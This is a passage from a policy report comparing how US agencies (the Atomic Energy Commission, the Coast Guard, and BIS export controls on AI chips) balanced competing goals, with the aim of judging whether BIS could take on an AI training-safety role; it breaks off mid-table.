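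The goals came into open conflict over emergency cooling. After a reactor shuts down, its fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 7% of what it produces at full power, which can be 200 megawatts in a large plant. If a main pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt within minutes unless an emergency system floods it with new water. By the late 1960s, companies were ordering much larger reactors, and engineers doubted that the surrounding building would contain a melted core. Safety therefore depended on the emergency system, which nobody had tested at full size.

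In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at the commission's test station in Idaho ran tests on a model reactor with a core nine inches across. Most of the emergency water escaped through the simulated break instead of reaching the core. The model was too small and simple to prove that a real plant would fail in the same way, but the results contradicted the computer predictions the commission had relied on to license plants.

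The commission went on licensing reactors. In June 1971 it issued interim standards that required companies to show by calculation that the metal around the fuel would stay below 2,300°F in an accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a Massachusetts group of critics, challenged the standards, and the commission opened a hearing in January 1972 that ran into the summer of 1973. Some of the strongest evidence against the standards came from the commission's own researchers in Idaho and at the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, who testified that they did not trust the calculations.

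Part of the trouble was that the division that developed reactors also controlled the money for safety research. Its director, Milton Shaw, cared most about a new type of reactor called the breeder. The regulatory staff, who reviewed license applications, had almost no research budget of their own. In September 1972 Robert Gillette reported in *Science* that researchers blamed Shaw's division for cutting or delaying work on the safety of ordinary reactors. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict much the same, because a working breeder would have been a visible success for Shaw and a prevented accident would not.

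In May 1973, before Congress acted, the commission's new chair, the biologist Dixy Lee Ray, moved safety research from Shaw to a division of its own, and Shaw resigned. The final standards, issued in December 1973, lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and tightened the rules for the calculations, but critics still thought them too weak. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission with its own research office, and research and development to a separate agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

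The dispute over reactor cooling was only one reason for the split. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 had made energy supply an urgent problem, and President Nixon wanted a single agency to develop all energy sources. The nuclear industry was also tired of slow licensing and hoped that an independent regulator would work faster and win more public trust. Congress might have waited much longer to separate the two goals if safety had been the only argument.

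Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission did not change everyone's habits. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, a presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny found that the old attitude of promotion still influenced the new regulator. Many of the regulator's staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission. However, a test with a small working reactor in Idaho in December 1978 showed that emergency cooling worked better than the official calculations had assumed, so the Atomic Energy Commission may have been right about the cooling. Its failure was to keep licensing plants before it knew, and to leave the research that could have settled the question to people with other priorities.

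### The Coast Guard after 2002

The Coast Guard had military and police duties before September 11, 2001, but much of its everyday work was rescuing people at sea, inspecting ships, maintaining buoys and protecting fisheries. After the attacks it had to guard American ports as well. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 moved it from the Transportation Department to the new Department of Homeland Security, and members of Congress worried that the older work would suffer.

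Section 888 of the act was meant to prevent this. It lists six missions as unrelated to homeland security (marine safety, search and rescue, aids to navigation, living marine resources, which mostly means fisheries, marine environmental protection and ice operations) and five as homeland security missions (port security, drug interdiction, migrant interdiction, defense readiness and other law enforcement). The department must keep the Coast Guard's ability to perform all its missions "intact and without significant reduction". The secretary may not substantially reduce the missions without a further act of Congress, except under a waiver of up to 90 days. The department's inspector general must audit the performance of every mission each year.

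The first effects appeared before the move. GAO told Congress in early 2003 that port security was taking far more effort than before the attacks. Search and rescue had stayed at about its old level, while work on fisheries and drugs had fallen sharply and not recovered. Rescue probably held up because the Coast Guard cannot ignore a distress call, and the public notices when no one responds. The act counts drug interdiction as a homeland security mission, but that did not protect it when ships had to guard harbors.

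Later audits mostly compare the two groups of missions. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Annual Review of the United States Coast Guard's Mission Performance (FY 2009)* (2010) covers resource hours (the hours that ships, boats and aircraft spend on each mission) from fiscal 2001 to 2009. Defense Daily's *IG*, a news report on that audit, notes that fiscal 2009 was the eighth year in a row that the security missions received more hours than the others. The balance therefore shifted in fiscal 2002, which began three weeks after the attacks.

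The older missions later regained some ground. According to Maritime Professional's *DHS Review of USCG Mission Performance* (2009), the gap narrowed to 10% in fiscal 2008 but widened again to 12% in fiscal 2009. *Giving More than 100%*, on Chuck Hill's CG Blog, quotes the shares for individual missions from one of these audits.

| Mission | Group | Share of resource hours |
|---|---|---|
| Port security | Security | 25.3% |
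| Drug interdiction | Security | 11.2% |
| Migrant interdiction | Security | 10.6% |
| Search and rescue | Older | 8.2% |
| Defense readiness | Security | 7.8% |
| Marine safety | Older | 7.3% |
| Other law enforcement | Security | 0.9% |
| The remaining four missions together | Older | 28.7% |

The five security missions add up to 55.8% and the older missions to 44.2%, which fits the gap reported for fiscal 2009. Port security alone took about three times as many hours as search and rescue.

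These figures are shares of total hours, so a mission's share can fall even when its hours do not. If the total grew by 30%, a mission whose share fell from 10% to 8% would still get 4% more hours. The inspector general did not verify the data, and Chuck Hill's CG Blog objects that the audits add up the hours of large ships, small boats and aircraft as if they were interchangeable.

Resource hours also leave out most marine safety work, because inspecting a ferry in port does not require a ship or an aircraft. That work had been getting worse, and in 2007 the head of the Coast Guard asked a retired vice admiral, James Card, to review it. Card reported that many people in the shipping industry believed the service no longer considered marine safety an important mission. They complained that inspectors lacked experience and changed posts too soon. Some members of Congress wanted to give the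 work to another agency. The Coast Guard responded with a plan to hire more inspectors and improve their careers, and in 2010 Congress wrote qualifications for marine safety staff into law.

Section 888 probably helped the older missions, since it made neglect harder to hide and gave Congress figures to ask about every year. But we cannot measure how much it helped, because there is no similar agency without such a law to compare with the Coast Guard. It protected ships and aircraft better than it protected the skill of inspectors, which auditors could not count.

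### The four cases compared

| Case | First goal | Added goal | What officials did when the goals conflicted | What changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Reading foreign communications | Protecting private communications at home | Kept export limits that weakened American products, and delayed civilian standards | Market demand, a threat of legislation, and NSA's own new priorities |
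| Satellites | Helping American companies sell and launch satellites | Keeping rocket knowledge from China | Let some technical help reach China without proper review | A scandal and a strict law, which Congress partly reversed 14 years later |
| Nuclear power | Developing atomic energy | Protecting the public from private reactors | Continued to license plants while tests cast doubt on emergency cooling | Public hearings, dissent by staff, separate research money, and the split of 1974 |
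| Coast Guard | Rescue, ship safety, navigation and fisheries | Guarding ports against attack | Moved ships and aircraft to port security, and let ship inspection decline | Annual audits, complaints from the shipping industry, and a law on staff qualifications |

The first goal prevailed for years in the encryption and nuclear cases. At the Coast Guard, however, a new security goal displaced older work, and in the satellite case, denying exports took priority over promoting them. Both new goals had strong support in Congress and arrived with a shock that the public had noticed. How long a goal has been in place may therefore matter less than who will complain if officials neglect it.

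The four cases differ in ways that make them useful to compare, but they cannot establish how often goal displacement happens. An agency that quietly balanced two goals for 30 years would have been much less likely to attract hearings, audits and historians, so it would be less likely to be studied here. Several causes also acted at once in every case, and we cannot rerun a case without one of them to measure its effect.

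The four cases also match the question about BIS only in part. Safety was not the added goal for satellites, and at the Coast Guard it was among the older goals that needed protection. Encryption companies wanted the stronger products that would have made Americans safer. Only the Atomic Energy Commission had to impose an added safety goal on domestic companies that did not welcome it. The commission had full legal authority over their plants, which BIS does not have over AI training.

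## What export-control agencies are told to do and measured by

The fear that denial would push safety aside at BIS assumes that Congress and the bureau's leaders reward denial. Their documents only partly support this assumption. They include many figures on speed and enforcement, fewer on denial and none on safety, and they also assign BIS a large task unrelated to exports.

### The purposes in the statute

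Congress set out the purposes of export controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act's policy statement (50 U.S.C. § 4811, as of September 2024) permits controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only as far as they are necessary either to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential and so harm American security, or to advance American foreign policy significantly or meet international obligations. It also lists more specific purposes, including preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, keeping American forces superior and protecting human rights.

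Under the third paragraph, national security requires the United States to lead in science, technology and manufacturing, which in turn requires American companies to be competitive in world markets. Officials must keep evaluating how controls affect this leadership and avoid harming it. The last paragraph allows them to use their powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the other ten. Read literally, this would rule out nearly every control, since few restrictions on sales make the seller more competitive. It is more workable to read it as requiring officials to weigh all the objectives each time. On either reading, Congress wrote the promotion goal into the law, so it is more than a habit of the Commerce Department.

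None of the objectives mentions harm from careless development. The closest is to control items for use in terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or "activities undertaken specifically to cause" serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The word "specifically" suggests intent, so the policy probably would not cover a model that shut down a power grid because its developer had tested it badly, though it might cover one that could help someone build a biological weapon. The foreign policy clause is broader, and a president who made AI safety an aim of American diplomacy could cite it to restrict chip exports to a careless developer abroad. Officials would still have to consider the effect on American competitiveness.

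### What BIS counts

BIS's official documents have paired its two older goals, promoting trade and protecting security, for at least twenty years. Its *FY 2006 Annual Performance Plan* called them "mutually reinforcing objectives", and its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) still includes both in the bureau's core mission. But the 2026 request would have shifted the balance of spending. BIS divides its budget between "Defense Related Activities" and "Other Advancement of Commerce", and the defense share would have risen from 61% in fiscal 2024 to 79%.

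The 2026 request also emphasizes imports. Under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, BIS investigates whether imports threaten national security, and the president can respond with tariffs. Export Administration, the part of BIS that handles licenses, conducts these investigations. In mid-2025 it was investigating eight groups of products, from copper to medicines, and administering tariffs on steel and aluminum. For 2026 it planned to expand the investigations, drop license requirements it considered unnecessary, and concentrate its reviewers on the riskiest exports.

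BIS's performance measures are spread across several documents. Its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) includes an appendix for its annual performance plan, but the contents page of the 2026 request lists no such appendix. In *Protect U.S. Critical and Emerging Technology*, a goal for September 2025, BIS promised to explain its rules to at least 2,500 companies, governments and other parties. It also promised 15% more enforcement outcomes and more end-use checks, which are visits to see whether foreign buyers are genuine and use American items as agreed.

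Congress separately requires a yearly report on subjects including processing times, enforcement and the effect of controls on American technological leadership. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* describes an amendment that requires the report to also cover license applications involving companies on the Entity List. The table sorts the main figures in BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* by the goal they serve.

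| Goal | What BIS reports | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Average time to process a license application | 62 days in 2025 |
| Enforcement | Civil and criminal penalties | About $324 million in 2025 |
| Enforcement | Indictments | 162 in 2025 |
| Enforcement | End-use checks | 1,840 in fiscal 2025 |
| Denial | New licenses for companies on the Entity List | 16 from April to December 2025 |
| Denial | Parties added to the Entity List | 142 in 2025 |
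| Promotion | Chip agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | No measure of results |
| Protection from imports | Section 232 investigations | "More" than under any earlier administration |
| Safety | Nothing | None |

Enforcement figures vary too much from year to year to measure anyone's work well. Civil penalties rose from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025, but $95 million of that came from one company, Cadence Design Systems, which had sold chip-design software and hardware to listed parties in China. In its 2026 request, BIS credited each agent with an average of more than $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012. But in the fiscal year before the request, civil penalties and criminal fines came to about $11.5 million, or roughly $77,000 for each of about 150 agents. BIS also reported more than 2,600 seizures of goods for fiscal 2024 and only 232 for fiscal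 2025. The drop is so large that the bureau may have changed how it counts seizures.

Fines still have a practical appeal because they bring in money. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). But Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that strong rewards should not be tied to a result that depends so much on luck, and such rewards would also crowd out other work.

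Enforcement and denial also overlap less than one might expect. The convictions in the 2025 annual report include one in a scheme to supply drones to drug smugglers in Mexico and another for false export papers that helped a ring smuggle stolen vehicles. Both cases were legitimate enforcement, but neither kept technology from an adversary state.

One of the two denial figures suggests that BIS has become stricter, and the other suggests the opposite. BIS states that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, an average of about 390 every nine months over four years, compared with 16 in the last nine months of 2025. Some of that fall could reflect fewer applications. But BIS added 142 parties to the list in 2025, less than a third of the 465 that GAO recorded for fiscal 2023.

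Neither figure shows whether adversaries obtained less technology. BIS told Congress only that the controls had "a positive impact" on national security and on American technological leadership. It has no public measure of outcomes for either of these older goals. Denial still has an advantage over safety because officials can point to seizures, listings and refused licenses as signs of effort, though these don't measure results.

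### What license statistics can tell us

According to the 2025 annual report, BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in the calendar year, but the report does not break them down into approved, denied and returned. In fiscal 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications and approved 85% of them. It therefore denied or returned about 5,700. A return is not necessarily a refusal, because the exporter may have left out information or may not have needed a license.

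An approval rate of 85% makes BIS look more lenient than it is, because companies rarely spend money on applications they expect it to refuse. Suppose that exporters would like to make 1,000 sales and that BIS would refuse 300 of them. If the exporters correctly foresee 270 of the refusals and don't apply for those sales, BIS receives 730 applications and denies 30. Its denial rate is about 4%, although its policy has stopped 30% of the sales. If BIS became less predictable but no stricter, exporters would submit more applications that it would refuse, and the denial rate would rise.

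The rate also combines very different cases, since a laser for a German factory counts as much as a shipment of advanced chips. A bureau could approve nearly everything for allies and almost nothing for China and still report a high approval rate. To judge how strict BIS is, we would need separate figures by destination and type of item, and an estimate of the sales that companies never attempted.

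Processing times have caused a more public argument. BIS compares its 2025 average of 62 days with the legal limit of 90 and the 2024 average of 60, and adds that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work. Its critics compare the 62 days with 38 in 2023. Both comparisons are correct, but on these figures most of the increase since 2023 came before the present leadership took office in 2025.

However, the average covers only applications that BIS has finished processing. If officials decided 80 out of 100 applications in 40 days each and left the other 20 untouched for a year, the average would stay at 40 days until they decided some of those 20. Complaints about old, undecided cases are therefore important. Companies surveyed for the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) described applications that had been pending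 for one to two years. Of the companies surveyed, 56% said that similar applications had taken one to three months before the current administration.

The council represents companies that do business with China, and those with stuck applications had the most reason to answer its survey. Still, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) made a similar charge in a July 2026 letter. It cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely despite the 90-day limit, and accused the bureau of slowing its licensing work "to a trickle". The total for 2025 was about 20% lower than in 2023, a substantial fall but much smaller than "a trickle" suggests. The claim about held applications is more serious, and BIS's published average can't disprove it.

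If evaluators took three extra weeks to examine a developer's tests, the delay would appear in the one figure that exporters, senators and BIS's leaders all watch.

### Where new money and staff have gone

GAO found that BIS's budget roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and fiscal 2024, a 52% increase after inflation, and that its funded positions grew from 403 to 585. Very few of the new positions went to licensing. The table combines GAO's counts with those in the 2026 budget request.

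| Part of BIS | Fiscal 2013 | Fiscal 2024 | Requested for fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Administration (licenses, rules, import investigations) | 217 | 218 | 237 |
| Export Enforcement | 171 | 247 | 473 |
| Management, including the office for communications technology | 15 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 403 | 585 | 830 |

More than half of the growth up to 2024 went to the communications office, which BIS created in 2022 to keep foreign adversaries' products out of American networks, vehicles and data centers. Unlike the licensing staff, this office has power over transactions inside the United States, but only those that involve a foreign adversary. It could not review a careless American developer with no such connection.

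The number of license applications BIS processed rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023. That is an increase from about 114 to 174 applications per position in Export Administration. The ratio is rough because the office has many other duties and applications differ in difficulty.

GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for the staff it needed. In 2016 the bureau assessed its workload as the basis for a five-year budget strategy, but it stopped mentioning the strategy in its budget requests after fiscal 2017, and the employees who worked on it had since left. BIS told the auditors that unpredictable budgets discouraged it from planning more than a year ahead. It gave them a newer assessment from March 2024, but not the model behind its staffing estimates. Commerce agreed to GAO's recommendation to prepare a long-term plan, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in April 2026. The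 majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which studied how American chips reached Russia, had also concluded in December 2024 that BIS lacked the resources to enforce its controls properly.

The budget has since grown, mostly to pay for investigators. Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, less than the $303 million the bureau had requested, and the bureau asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027 (Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* quotes one of the bureau's aims, to "deny adversaries access to U.S. technologies". Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that enforcement would grow from 299 positions to 669 (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). If Congress agreed, more than 60% of BIS's positions would be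 in enforcement, up from 42% in 2024. The Office of Management and Budget's *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2027* also presents the money as a way to carry out more Section 232 investigations of imports.

Departures could offset some of this growth. The letter from the Senate Banking Committee says that the Commerce Department lost roughly 20% of its staff and that this caused delays at BIS. That figure covers the whole department, including the weather service and the census, so it does not show how many licensing officers left. But BIS has only about 220 positions for licensing, rules and import investigations, so even 20 departures would matter, especially if they included the few people who understood advanced chips.

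### Who could judge a training run

A safety goal would require evaluators who can recognize, among other things, when a developer's own tests are too easy. The technical staff in BIS's budget requests do different work. In mid-2025, Export Administration had 33 of them supporting about 150 criminal investigators by making license determinations (deciding whether an item needed a license) for enforcement cases. The bureau asked for 19 more, described as engineers, chemists and biologists, who would also appear as technical witnesses in court.

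BIS justified the 19 positions as keeping the ratio of technical staff to investigators roughly the same. But it also asked for 193 more investigators. With both increases, each technical employee would have supported between six and seven investigators instead of between four and five, so the new engineers would have had little time for anything else. The 2027 request included 38 engineers for the same two tasks.

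Some of this expertise would be useful for AI safety. A biologist who decides whether laboratory equipment needs a license could help judge whether a model gives dangerous advice on growing a virus. An engineer who knows how chips perform together could estimate whether a cluster is large enough for frontier training. Neither would necessarily know how to find out whether a model behaves differently during tests, or whether a determined user could get around its safeguards.

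BIS once requested money for AI safety. Its 2025 budget request included $8.9 million and ten positions to "secure the safety and trustworthiness" of AI, as President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required. The money was 4% of the whole request. Seven of the positions were for the communications office and three were for Export Administration. Those three came with $5.6 million, so most of that sum must have been for something other than salaries.

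President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress kept BIS's 2025 budget at the previous year's $191 million, and the 2026 request included only two increases, one for more investigators and one for the engineers who support them. Commerce's model evaluators remain at CAISI, outside the bureau.

### What the other departments want

The statute's purposes match fairly closely the concerns each department already brings to license reviews. The Defense Technology Security Administration, which reviews exports for the Defense Department, can cite military superiority. State can cite human rights, Energy can cite nuclear proliferation, and Commerce can cite competitiveness. Even Defense has some reason to approve sales, because one of the statute's purposes is to help American and allied forces work together.

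BIS takes most of the blame for slow decisions, although the other departments' reviews cause part of the wait. In the US-China Business Council survey, 30% of companies thought that BIS largely or moderately followed its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47% for other export-control agencies, such as the Defense office and Energy. Those agencies may do better work, or companies may simply see less of it.

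A reviewer at Defense has little to lose by recommending that a license be denied, since Commerce receives the complaints about lost sales. Defense is therefore likely to support denials, but not necessarily AI safety goals. A careless developer in California, for example, sells no technology to a foreign army and may well be one of Defense's suppliers. Energy has more technical expertise, because its national laboratories run some of the world's largest computers and employ people who train AI models on them, but its role in licensing covers only exports.

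### Too strict or too close to exporters?

Congress and presidents have struggled for decades to balance security and competitiveness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). People who deal with BIS still disagree about which of the two it favors.

Exporters tend to see the export-control agency as a security agency that restricts too much and decides too slowly. Their best evidence is how long licenses take. Transport Topics reported that licenses for chips bound for allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, twice the overall average for fiscal 2023, according to data the Semiconductor Industry Association collected from members including Intel and AMD.

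Others see BIS as a trade agency that is too close to the companies it regulates. Treasury Secretary Bessent's complaint about the delay in listing Megaspeed fits this view, as does the evidence that BIS removed license conditions without consulting the departments that had wanted them. In the 2025 annual report, BIS's current leaders similarly accuse their predecessors of "rubber-stamping" license applications. They have a political interest in appearing stricter, though the fall in licenses for listed companies is some evidence that they are.

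The delays are weaker evidence of strictness than exporters suggest. An agency that wanted to keep chips from China would have no reason to make a Canadian buyer wait 76 days. A shortage of licensing staff, a rule that senior officials must approve every case, or neglect of routine work would better explain the wait. In the same year that chips for allies were held up, BIS also helped negotiate large sales that the president wanted to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

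Both readings could be right about different cases. The second is no more encouraging for a safety goal than the first, because the companies that train frontier models are among the exporters' largest chip customers.

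## How chip controls have been used since 2022

Exporters and their critics can each cite decisions since 2022 that fit their view of BIS. Until early 2025, the bureau's main chip rules served the denial goal. President Trump then gave up some restrictions on China in return for money and trade concessions, and in November 2026 his administration tightened others. If the government sets denial aside this readily for other aims, denial may not be the dominant goal that would displace safety.

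### The controls of 2022 and 2023

On October 7, 2022, BIS introduced license requirements for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. It also restricted exports of chipmaking machines and limited Americans' dealings in these technologies anywhere in the world, even when they supplied no American product. BIS later said the purpose was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

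The 2022 rule relied partly on how quickly a chip exchanges data with other chips, so a seller could avoid it by slowing down the connection while keeping most of the computing power. In October 2023 BIS switched to performance density, which compares computing power with the size of the chip, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. Sellers also had to notify BIS before exporting certain chips just under the new limit. Because Chinese buyers had been obtaining chips through third countries, BIS extended the license requirements to 43 countries.

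Officials replaced the old measure after a year, although Merton would have expected them to keep using it. But they replaced it to serve a goal their leaders cared about, so we cannot assume they would fix a faulty safety test as quickly.

The 2023 rules also allowed for some promotion. BIS would presume approval for certain products that faced foreign competition, and it tried not to interfere unduly with Americans who worked for American or allied companies. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes American leadership in AI as the bureau's primary concern. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 rules, so officials had seen what large models could do. They responded by tightening the limits on China and placed no new duty on American developers.

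In January 2025, BIS published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule on the checks that chip factories should make. Its purpose was again to keep restricted buyers from getting advanced chips.

### Selling the H200 to China

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 to China, and its competitor AMD could sell the MI325X. The US government would take 25%. Thirty-eight days later, BIS published a rule to carry this out. According to the law firm Pillsbury, officials now judge license applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is BIS's measure of computing power, and memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory.

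Besides the limits on volume and remote use, the notice in the Federal Register (2026) requires an independent laboratory to check every shipment before it leaves the United States. This requirement also gave the government a way to collect its money. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, so the chips enter the United States for testing on their way to China, and importers owe a 25% tariff when the chips arrive. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government chose a tariff.

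Officially, the tariff has a different purpose. In his proclamation, published on govinfo, President Trump cited the Commerce Secretary's finding that semiconductor imports threatened national security because American factories could not meet demand. But the tariff covers only two narrow bands of chips, according to the criteria LexBlog lists. One band, which includes the H200, runs from a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500. Taxing chips that enter the country only for testing does little to build American factories, so the tariff makes more sense as a charge on sales to China.

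Under Secretary Kessler defended the new policy in terms of the promotion goal, predicting that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued during months of lobbying that keeping American companies out of China could help Chinese chipmakers. If he was right, some sales would also serve the denial goal, because Chinese companies that bought American chips would order fewer from Chinese factories. But they would meanwhile use the American chips to train Chinese models.

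The administration accepted this argument only for older chips. It never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell its newer Blackwell chips in China. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, the H200 is two generations behind the company's leading products.

Huang's argument also assumed that the Chinese government would let Chinese companies buy the chips. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, as Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. Deliveries then picked up, and in the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips and related products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. If the tariff applied to the full price of all these products, it would have raised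 about $600 million.

On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments. She gave no reason and did not say whether shipments would resume. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries a Reuters report, says about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The Chinese government wanted to reduce its dependence on American technology, and by late 2026 it was doing more than American officials to keep these chips out of China.

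### The ownership rule

A company on the Entity List could avoid its restrictions by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. BIS tried to stop this on September 29, 2025, with a rule that extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. Blank Rome (2025) explains that the rule aligned BIS's diversion policy with the Treasury's financial sanctions, which already worked this way.

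The ownership rule lasted six weeks. President Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, and China suspended new restrictions on exports of rare earths (metals needed for magnets and electronics). BIS then suspended the rule for a year from November 10. BIS (2025) promised to keep evaluating American security interests during the suspension, after which the rule would return automatically.

In November 2026, BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to January 10, 2027, with *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). The notice cites the bureau's legal powers but gives no policy reason. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the trade truce with China had been extended to the same date.

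In this case, a denial rule became something to bargain with. China made concessions to have it suspended because the rule threatened Chinese companies. A safety rule for foreign developers could be bargained over too. For example, if BIS required French companies to train AI models carefully in order to get chips, France could ask for relief from that requirement during tariff talks.

### The Megaspeed dispute

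In 2024, American officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner, on suspicion that it had diverted AI chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. In December 2025 it said that inspections and reviews involving BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers. None of the three has publicly confirmed this, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* (2026).

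Treasury Secretary Bessent complained on November 13, 2026, that Commerce controlled the decision on a listing, and said that Treasury, Defense, State and the Trade Representative's office, which negotiates trade agreements, supported one, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*. Townhall (2026), a conservative news site, quotes a similar later account of the departments' positions from Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican who had pressed for the listing.

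The news site Axios reported that Bessent asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick at a White House meeting on November 5 why Megaspeed was not on the list, and that Lutnick promised to look into it. A Commerce spokesperson denied that the two men had this conversation.

According to unnamed sources whose accounts IBTimes UK summarizes, White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick since autumn 2025, but he had resisted because a listing could worsen trade tensions with China. Kessler reportedly told other officials that the decision belonged to the secretary.

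Bessent's side may have had enough votes on the End-User Review Committee to add a company. If Treasury took part, State, Defense and Treasury held three of the five votes, which is enough. Without Treasury, State and Defense held two of four and needed Energy's support. The Trade Representative has no vote. These accounts don't cover Energy's position or whether the committee voted. Perhaps nobody submitted a formal proposal, the members agreed to wait, or Commerce ignored the 30-day deadline for a vote. Commerce would have overridden the others only in the last case.

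The criminal investigation offers a less political explanation for the delay. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) summarizes a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments. Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Justice later took the lead in the criminal case. The New York Times reported that Justice then asked Commerce to pause its own work. Prosecutors may not want another agency to act against a suspect before they are ready. Secrecy cannot be the only reason for the delay, because Megaspeed publicly discussed the inspections in December 2025.

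Neither explanation accounts for the other companies that BIS left alone. In March 2025, BIS listed 80 parties at once, including Chinese organizations that it accused of developing AI and supercomputers for customers close to the military, according to Space Daily's *US imposes trade restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China*. After October 2025, it listed nobody for about 13 months. The government also held off listing the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The same secretary and under secretary were in office before and after October 2025, but President Trump had meanwhile agreed to a truce with China. Trade policy is therefore the most likely reason for the general pause, and probably part of the reason for the delay over Megaspeed.

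Commerce finally listed Megaspeed on November 23, along with six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips, as *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports.

Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council under President Biden, doubted that the listing would have much effect. BIS had left out Footnote 4, a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, and most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever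 they are made. Under the listing, BIS will also review suppliers' applications to sell to Megaspeed with a presumption of denial, instead of case by case.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in data centers abroad instead of buying or smuggling them. In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of these chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not say whether this covered data centers that rented out their chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, and links this to new data centers that served Chinese customers.

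The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, capped such renting without a license at 12 million TPP. BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the number of operations the chip performs each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A technical note that Gomsa (2026) reproduces gives the example of a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800. Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000 and the cap is equivalent to about 750 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 16,000).

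This is a small amount for the industry. The Chinese internet companies that received 10,000 licensed H200s each, for example, got more than 13 times as much computing power, since the H200 has about the same TPP. WilmerHale also calls the threshold low, noting that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a license. An operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's work among linked data centers, because BIS adds up their computing power.

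BIS now says the 2023 rule already covered renting when a restricted company buys the chips or uses more than half of a data center's computing power. It has asked companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The table shows how the two controls apply when a Chinese company rents H100s that it did not buy.

| Chips in the data center | Chips the Chinese company rents | Share of the total | TPP rented | 2023 control, as BIS reads it | November 2026 control |
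|---|---|---|---|---|---|
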